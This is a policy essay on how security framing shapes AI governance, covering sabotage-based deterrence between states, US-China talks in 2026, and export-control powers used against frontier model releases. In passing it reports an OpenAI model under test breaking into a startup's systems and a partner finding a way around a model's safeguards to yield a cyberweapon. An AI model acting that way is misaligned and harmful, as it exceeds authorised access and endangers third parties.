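*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that restraint can come from deterrence between states, outside domestic law. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with espionage, move on to cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They expect this threat to deter any state from making an open bid for dominance.

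Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, which the USCC had recommended four months earlier, because they expect it to provoke such attacks. They combine deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under nonproliferation, governments track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and companies guard their model weights. Competitiveness includes making more chips domestically.

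Unlike the Senate bill, the threat of sabotage would restrain AI development directly. But a state can time an attack well only if it knows how far its rival has got. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but they would show little sign of a better training method inside an old one. A government that misjudges its rival's progress might attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one has succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest clearer rules of escalation, remote sites for data centres and inspections to make such mistakes less likely.

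Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count a pre-emptive strike on data centres among the worst possible results of national securitization, while *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of such a strike to keep the peace. Both judgements can be right, since a deterrent may work for decades and then fail catastrophically. Either way, the restraint comes from a foreign government rather than a civilian regulator. That government decides when a project has gone too far, and the company cannot appeal to a court.

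In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reached almost the opposite conclusion about a national project. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that companies in a close race could not risk slowing down at the most dangerous moment, when AI systems began to improve their successors. A government-led project with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time for safety, for instance by taking extra months to make its systems reliably obedient, but a two-month lead would be too short for this. Once the American advantage was clear, Washington could also offer China a share of the benefits in return for ending the race.

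Using a lead to make time for caution is a serious answer to the claim that racing and caution are incompatible, but officials who obtained emergency funds by warning of defeat will find it hard to announce that the lead is now large enough to slow down. They also can't be sure how large it is. In the nearest precedent, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years after 1945, much longer than its present lead in AI, and the plan for international atomic control still failed during that time.

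### Why great powers put the nation before humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied that failure as an example of failed macrosecuritization. In his 2023 dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears 1987–2023*, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all humankind. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers. Sears found that the outcome depends mainly on whether those powers reach a consensus or remain rivals.

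He traces this to two competing security stories. In one, humanity is the referent object and the technology is the threat. In the other, the nation is the referent object and another state is the threat. The first can make agreement possible. When the second prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger and put national power ahead of human survival. Buzan and Wæver had suggested that the national story tends to last longer because a nation has a clear outsider to define itself against and humanity does not.

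Sears examined three historical cases: the attempt to control atomic energy internationally between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. He used three variables to explain which story wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much influence domestic groups have over the officials they need to persuade, and what those groups want
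- what political leaders believe about the threats

This theory directly challenges positive linkage. If Sears is right, an advocate who calls AI a national security problem to get a safety rule may strengthen the story that blocks international limits.

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of three variables, and the third was unfinished when he wrote. The biological case also shows that rivals can reach agreement, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention in the middle of the Cold War. Unlike in the atomic case, neither government had to admit to giving up a decisive weapon. The Soviet government did not in fact give up its biological weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise expect the choice to depend partly on how large an advantage governments think advanced AI will bring.

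*My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a journal article building on Sears, gives disagreement about the danger as another reason such technology becomes entrenched. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether the weapons threatened all humanity and whether the threat called for extraordinary measures. The article suggests that AI may become entrenched for the same reason.

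Sears instead proposed a policy of "existential security", which would protect humankind rather than the nation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Wæver's warning about elites applies here on a larger scale, since the states that claimed to speak for humanity would probably be the ones that already dominate it.

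### The US-China talks of 2026

Sears's theory implies that Washington and Beijing could agree that AI is dangerous but would resist any limit that might cause either to lose its position. Their talks in autumn 2026 offer a test. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The discussions left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House.

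Both governments then published what they had agreed. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words. Neither text limits what anyone may train or release. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

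According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is close to what Sears would predict, and it is better evidence than the absence of a limit alone because Trump himself gave national advantage as his reason.

The claims about the November meeting in Shenzhen were larger, but they came mainly from one official, Bessent. Before the meeting, he said in prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,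 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own appeal and mentions no pledge about military AI.

One government's description of a joint agreement calls for a little caution. In September the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still called it AI. Bessent may have described the military understanding accurately, but a promise known only from his interview is easier for either side to reinterpret. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the promise would work. Even if both kept it perfectly, it would restrict only the use of AI in war, not the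 development or release of frontier models.

Competition continued alongside the diplomacy. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He treated AI as both a shared hazard and an asset to win, and only the second view led to a binding restriction that week.

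Sears's theory explains limits well, but it explains the incident channel less well. Two governments that distrust each other can still want to prevent an accident from looking like an attack. This is a modest case of positive linkage that doesn't require either government to put humanity first. Some commentators compared the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which had a similar purpose and did not end the nuclear arms race.

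Xi's appeal at Shenzhen, as Xinhua reported it, was closer to the view that the technology itself is the threat. He asked the two countries to guard against the danger together and named no rival state as its source.

Xi's appeal bears on Sears's third variable, the beliefs of political leaders, although a leader may make such an appeal for diplomatic effect as well as from conviction. Much of the American argument against restraint depends on the assumption that Chinese officials are indifferent to the danger, and the appeal is some evidence against that. But Xi proposed no specific limit, and it is harder to tell whether he would accept one on Chinese developers.

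## The view that security framing moves control to the executive

The American chip controls that accompanied the Shenzhen meeting took effect without a vote in Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), became binding on publication, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department, but it said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

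Supporters of the third view of securitization accept that a government that treats AI as a security matter may keep its restrictions on AI or add new ones. They object that the president and a few officials come to control those restrictions, and that the people affected have fewer ways to learn about a decision, argue against it or challenge it in court.

### Two versions of the argument

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes a political version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals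 from Anthropic's two newest models. Conner argues that no developer could regard the invitation as voluntary after that. He calls the result de facto licensing, because companies wait for the government's approval even though no statute requires them to.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came close to confirming this. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure.

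Conner's main worry is abuse. An administration could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. Conner presents these as possibilities and doesn't show that any has happened. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell an abusive decision from an honest one.

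Conner grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with public requirements, mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever statute the government relied on, so officials could not avoid them by using an older law.

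The override is a weak check on the president. Since *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a law. The president can veto that law, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. If a restriction instead expired after a few weeks unless Congress renewed it, the president would need Congress's support to keep it in place.

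De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives specifics for much of what Conner leaves general. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, set a maximum length for the review, and let the company release the model if the review isn't finished by then. Officials who wanted to restrict the model for longer would have to cite their legal authority and give written reasons, and the company could appeal. She also wants public criteria for choosing the organisations that receive early access. About 100 had it by August 2026, and nobody outside the process knew how the government had approved them.

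Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, makes an argument that relies less on distrust of a particular president. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he finds the legal basis for the June action plausible for at least some of what the government wanted to control. But he objects that export law contains no standard for deciding when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. If the government intends to switch models on and off, he argues, Congress should decide when and by what process it may do so.

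Rozenshtein also notes that a measure officials describe as a limit on release can slow development as a side effect. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A control on a model's weights would therefore keep many of the company's own foreign researchers from accessing them, including some of the people needed to repair the model.

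### How security decisions avoid ordinary procedure

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, name its legal authority and consider the public's comments. It then publishes the final rule, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §553*. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside on the grounds that it is arbitrary, lacks support in the evidence or exceeds the agency's powers.

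The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, has a security exception to its rulemaking requirements, which do not apply "to the extent that there is involved" a "military or foreign affairs function". The exception removes the duty to give notice and take comments, but a court can still review the finished rule and decide whether it is arbitrary.

The scope of the exception is disputed. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on procedure, recommended that Congress narrow it and urged agencies to take comments voluntarily where appropriate. Congress has not changed the wording, but Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, finds that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exception over time. The Trump administration has tried to broaden it. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco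 Rubio declared cross-border trade a foreign affairs function, although lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether it is one.

For export controls, the government doesn't need this exception. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a much broader one (50 U.S.C. § 4821), which exempts functions exercised under the act from the APA's rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exceptions to this exemption concern civil penalties, so a company gets a formal hearing when the department proposes to fine it for breaking a control, but not when the department imposes the control. The president has to notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations, but on its face this duty doesn't cover a letter to a single company,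 because the letter doesn't amend the regulations.

An earlier export statute, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contained an exemption like Section 4821's but stated that Congress intended agencies to publish proposed controls for comment where practicable. Section 4821 has no such clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains that earlier export laws expired unless Congress renewed them, whereas the 2018 act is permanent. Congress therefore no longer has a regular occasion to bargain over how presidents use the power.

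An is-informed letter is the quickest way to impose export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a named item or deal with a named customer. The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the letter, which the government doesn't publish. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a stopgap while officials wrote a general rule to announce publicly.

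There is little checking inside the government either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Using such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a company's whole foreign business can therefore involve fewer departments than licensing one sale.

Classification adds another barrier. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models to cover, so a developer may not be able to predict whether its model will qualify. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the companion framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in October. A company that challenges a decision may have to do so without seeing the evidence. Judges have long been reluctant to intervene in such cases. In a 1948 ruling that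 Donohue quotes, the Supreme Court called it "intolerable" for courts to overturn executive decisions based on secret information that the courts do not have.

### What courts can still do

Section 4821 blocks the ordinary route to court and leaves only a narrow one, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. The Commerce Department, citing forced labour, had put a company that ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang on a list of restricted foreign buyers. The company argued that the statute authorized the list for dangers such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, not for human rights abuses.

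Because the act bars APA review, the company had to claim that the department had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. To win such a claim, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Showing that the agency misread the statute is not enough. The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. It also applied extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. The company did not get the injunction it requested.

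In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions don't apply to export cases, so the decision's effect on those cases is uncertain.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a good case that letting someone use a model is not an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein shares some of these doubts. He notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

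However, most of the Harvard essay's points depend on BIS's regulations and its past interpretations of them. In *Changji Esquel*, the judges doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim, so a company could lose even if it is right about what "release" means.

The statute may offer better arguments. The June letter cited section 4817, also in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, which lets the department control emerging technology through interim measures "such as by informing a person" that a licence is required. The section covers only technology that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a notice and comment period. A challenger could ask when the government identified frontier models in this way. The section also forbids the department to use this power on technology described in another law, which protects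 the exchange of informational materials such as books and films. Section 4817 thus applies that protection to the power the letter cited, although the Harvard essay treats it as missing from export law. Whether a model counts as informational material is an open question, and the department could instead rely on the other provision it cited, about military intelligence users.

Constitutional claims are a separate way to challenge the government in court, and judges will not read a statute as barring them unless Congress has said so very clearly. A developer might claim that the government took its property without a fair process, or that a licence requirement restricts speech, as litigants did over encryption software in the 1990s. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system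 should still include First Amendment protections.

The best-known limit on emergency power comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will. The ruling helps an AI company if the government has no statute to rely on, as with a flat ban on release under the June order. It helps much less against an export letter, because the government will say that Congress authorized the letter in 2018, and the dispute then returns to what the statute covers.

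In February 2026 the Supreme Court showed that it will enforce the limits of a president's statutory powers even when he has declared an emergency. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes the majority disclaiming any "special competence" in economics or foreign affairs, but the majority still interpreted the statute for itself. An AI company couldn't expect the same treatment, because the export act bars ordinary judicial review and the tariff challengers faced no such bar.

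They also had to wait nearly nine months after the first ruling for the Supreme Court's decision. The tariffs stayed in force during that time because the lower courts had paused their rulings against the government, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An importer can seek a refund of an unlawful tariff, but a company whose model is off the market for nine months may fall behind its competitors.

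Donohue cautions against concluding that security agencies are beyond the law. Courts have reviewed their actions under the APA in hundreds of cases, on subjects from border security to asset freezes. In 2014, a federal court in Oregon held that the procedure for challenging a place on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government revised the procedure. But challenges to export controls, unlike that case, are not open to ordinary review.

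### One limit imposed in two ways

Suppose the government wants to stop companies from giving foreign nationals access to any model that can write working cyberattacks for an unskilled user. Congress could set the limit by statute and leave the details to an agency, or the Commerce Department could send a letter to the company that has such a model.

| | Statute and public rule | Is-informed letter |
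|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, then a civilian agency within the limits Congress sets | Commerce Department officials, under the president |
| Steps | Both houses pass a bill and the president signs it; the agency proposes a rule, considers comments and publishes the final text | An official signs the letter and the company receives it |
| Time | Many months at least, often years | Hours |
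| Who must comply | Every company with such a model | The company named in the letter |
| Who may object | Anyone during the comment period; anyone the rule harms can then sue under the APA | The company, in private; in court, challengers have only narrow statutory claims and constitutional ones |
| How it ends | A new rulemaking with reasons, or another act of Congress | A second letter |

Executive action is faster than regulation by statute. Anthropic received its letter late on a Friday afternoon, and a customer's lawsuit put the deadline for compliance at about 90 minutes, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The delay in regulating by statute comes mostly from creating the system. Once it existed, it could be almost as quick, since Congress can give an agency power to issue immediate orders.

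The rights to object differ more than the table shows, because outsiders may not know that a letter exists. The June letter became public only because it shut down a widely used product. Eleven days later, a legal software company, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the export and emergency powers statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Anthropic negotiated with the department, which lifted part of the restriction after about two and a half weeks.

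A developer can recover its market sooner by negotiating than by suing, and it will need the same officials' goodwill when it releases its next model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest companies may prefer this system to a general law, because they expect to influence how officials use their discretion. Smaller developers, researchers and customers don't have the same access to officials. If the companies best able to sue seldom do, the legal limits on executive power will remain mostly untested.

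Because a letter is easy to withdraw, officials who have misjudged a model can correct the error in a day, while a mistaken threshold in a statute may last for years. But officials can also withdraw a justified restriction in return for a favour, and nobody outside would see the bargain.

### The fragility of executive rules

President Biden's order of October 2023 shows how a restraint on AI developers that is controlled by the president can change when the president does. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies about industrial capacity relevant to national defence, to make developers report large training runs. Developers also had to report how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model.

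In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have required such reports every quarter, and invited comments. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress did not have to vote on the change, and the new administration did not have to show that the reports were useless or too costly. The Defense Production Act stayed the same, so a later president could restore the duty just as quickly.

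Rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes under the export act can be nearly as fragile. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, but formally repealed it only in November 2026, as part of the BIS rule on remote access to chips. For about eighteen months, the rule remained in the regulations although the government did not intend to enforce it.

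These cases also help separate the effect of security framing from the effect of one president's habits. The Just Security essay describes government by discretion as a hallmark of Trump's second term, though one with older roots. Biden, a more conventional president, also used a defence statute and the export act to impose AI rules that Congress had not debated. Security law gave both presidents binding powers over AI companies when civilian law offered few. The causal link is clearer here than in the argument about deregulation, because the exemption follows directly from the legal label. Once officials act under the 2018 export act, the section 4821 exemption applies whether or not anyone has described AI as a matter of survival.

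### The case for executive control

Officials who defend these powers first argue that the government must be able to act quickly. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of the government and Anthropic had found a way around one model's safeguards that could produce a usable cyberweapon. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor and already known. If Sacks was right, 60 days of public comment would have been far too long, because attackers need only copy a working method and a company can't take back what its model has already told them.

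The second part of the defence is the need for secrecy. Attackers might learn how to exploit a model from a public notice explaining why it was dangerous, before anyone had repaired the affected software. Publishing the test that triggers a review could also help a developer train a model to score just below the limit.

Congress is also slow and seldom acts on a technical danger before an incident. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two congressmen, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after an OpenAI model under test had broken into a startup's systems. A government that waited for such a bill to pass would have had no way to respond to that incident or the next. Just Security similarly argues that the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders unless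 the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Deregulation can therefore increase executive discretion, because officials who have repealed the general rules must improvise when a dangerous model appears.

These are good reasons for letting the executive act first, but much weaker reasons for exempting it from review afterwards. The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but the agency must explain why, and a court can examine the explanation later. Secrecy doesn't require an exemption either. Terrorism is at least as sensitive a subject as a flaw in an AI model, yet a 1996 law lets a group go to court to challenge the State Department's decision to designate it a foreign terrorist organization. The judges may consider classified evidence that the government submits to them.

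The government can also publish the thresholds that trigger a review. De Mooy accepts that it should review models before release and keep its detailed tests classified. She points out that export rules have long included public technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the assessment methods stayed secret. If the government published a limit on computing power or general capability, developers would know when to expect a review without learning which attacks the testers try. The limit would be crude, since a model's size is not a reliable guide to its danger, so officials would still need some power to review a model that fell below it.

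When Keith Self, a Republican congressman, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies rather than pay for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That is a fair objection to a slow, general code of rules, but it does not justify making a company obey an emergency order for weeks without written reasons or a judge who can review them.

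## Security language and the rules adopted in the United States, the European Union and China

If security framing weakens civilian regulation, the governments that talk about AI most in security terms should have the loosest rules on it, and if the framing produces restraint, they should have the strictest. Researchers have begun to measure this language, and comparing their measurements with the rules gives a rough test of both claims. But security talk is only a securitizing move until somebody accepts it, and that acceptance has to be shown with separate evidence.

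### Whether anyone has accepted the claim

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is that the United States lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% answered 6 or higher and 37% answered 10. RAND read this as public agreement with the White House view that AI is a race the country must win, but a 6 out of 10 is a mild opinion. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where people chose a worded answer instead of a number, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important.

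A securitizing actor also claims that the danger is too urgent for ordinary rules. Most Americans apparently accept that the race matters, but not that it justifies dropping the rules. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used the same RAND survey to ask how important it is that someone monitor and oversee the most capable systems. Of the respondents, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% chose 10, a larger share than gave a 10 to winning the race.

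The public may not be the relevant audience, and in Floyd's account no audience needs to agree. By her definition, the American government securitized AI in June 2026 at the latest, when it cited a danger and applied export law to a product the law's drafters did not have in mind. By the stricter Copenhagen standard, the case is incomplete because neither Congress nor a court had endorsed the measure.

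Europe has had no such moment. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and governments and the European Parliament argued over it for three years through the normal legislative process. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng has argued that China's central government securitized AI to mobilize local officials, companies and the public behind its plans. His argument is plausible, but it faces Stritzel's difficulty with dictatorships, because we cannot say that citizens accepted a claim they were unable to refuse.

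### Enemies and regulations in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the most direct attempt to measure how Americans talk about AI and security. They took twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

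"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, compared with 457 for "regulation" and 255 for "adversary". Passages about regulation were often also about risk (66 overlaps) but almost never about an adversary (one overlap). Discussions of regulation and adversaries often appeared in different documents.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells illustrate this with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's order of October 2023. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in Biden's order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. They also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They conclude that security bodies tend to speak of threats and civilian departments of risks, in keeping with their mandates.

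These numbers depend on what each text was written to do, so they can't prove that military language crowds out regulation. A commission on national security has a mandate to discuss military matters, and a president who orders agencies to write rules will mention rules. The effect is clearer in a third text, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report in which "militarization" reached 43.7%, mostly because its subject was AI and national security.

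The comparison is also partly circular, because Biden's order was one of the main American rules on AI, so its language cannot be a separate cause of that rule. The percentages don't reflect that the order's reporting requirement was based on a security statute, the Defense Production Act.

The study covers only twenty-five texts, which the researchers chose by hand. They looked for official documents that explicitly discussed AI together with security, technological risk or emerging threats, which excludes most ordinary regulation. They did include texts that contradicted their expectations, and two of these, one of them a State Department statement, contained no security language. The researchers did not measure what happened to regulation afterwards. The study is good evidence that American institutions talk about AI in two distinct ways, but it provides very little evidence about which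 way leads to stricter rules.

### One vocabulary, three meanings

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) ask why the United States, the European Union and China all promise "safety" but regulate so differently. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction, they built a semantic network in which each term is a point and a line joins two terms that tend to occur near each other.

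Their program moved a window of fifteen words through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. Common words meet often by chance, so Guo and Zhang used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which corrects for this:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] ÷ ( −log₂ P(x, y) )

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 1 if the two terms always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. The researchers dropped the negative links, then calculated each term's degree centrality, which is the share of other terms it connects to, and its eigenvector centrality, which is high when those terms are also well connected.

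| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | High-risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

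Guo and Zhang infer that each jurisdiction regulates a different thing under the same name. European law treats AI as a product that an inspector (a "notified body") can certify. American policy treats it as a system that must be reliable, and each sector manages its own risks. Chinese policy treats it as infrastructure that must keep society stable. Guo and Zhang call this difference "structural incommensurability", and they expect international agreements on "AI safety" to fail unless someone translates between the three approaches.

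The European result is well supported. "Safety" and "health" share 715 windows, and the AI Act does borrow its mechanisms from product safety law. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" falls within only 15 windows in the whole American collection, 14 of them shared with "safety", and a single mention of a word produces 15 windows when each window is fifteen words long. The same is true of "reliability". The claim that Americans understand safety as technical performance therefore seems to rest on about one sentence. "Finance" occurs only six times, which is little evidence that it is a centre of American governance.

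Guo and Zhang's description of *anquan* as a "super-node" in the Chinese network has a similar problem. The word connects to 0.2857 of the terms there, exactly the same share as "safety" does in the other two networks. They also call it a bridge between technical and political language, but its betweenness, the usual measure of a bridge, is only 0.051, far below "research and development" at 0.298 and "algorithm" at 0.286. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, so some of the fusion that they attribute to the Chinese state comes from the language.

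Guo and Zhang's results for the United States also depend on which texts they chose. "Automated system" is the most common term in their American collection, ahead of "AI". The term is typical of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House paper from 2022, but not of the Trump administration's language. Guo and Zhang do not list all their documents, so a reader can't tell how far the American network describes policy after January 2025.

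They also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, and they do not measure how strict any rule is. They acknowledge that texts describe governance as officials intend it, which can differ from what officials enforce. Despite these objections, they give a useful warning to anyone counting words across countries, because similar terms can refer to different dangers. A Chinese official who writes *anquan* may be worried about rumours online, while "safety" in a European regulation may refer to a faulty medical device.

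### American and British wording since 2025

Official language has changed considerably since most of these texts appeared, and the changes don't closely match the rules. President Trump's order of 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) required agencies to find every action taken under Biden's revoked order that might "present obstacles" to American AI dominance, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. It gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

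This was the clearest act of deregulation in the period, yet its text contains hardly any security language. It lists national security last among three aims of dominance and includes the national security adviser among the officials in charge. It mentions no threat, adversary or emergency, and it does not mention China. The reasons it gives are free markets, innovation and freedom from "ideological bias". A researcher who counted words would score it as weak on security and strong on deregulation, the opposite of what the first view predicts.

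The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the American renaming, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The American centre nevertheless kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and began assessing foreign models. Neither institute had ever had the power to stop a release, and both tested models by agreement with the companies. The renamings therefore narrowed what the government looked for but did not remove any civilian control over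 releases.

On 29 September 2026 Trump went further and ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Under the policy clause quoted in webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

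Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, which would have to pass a law to change it. The current definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the federal term "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters.

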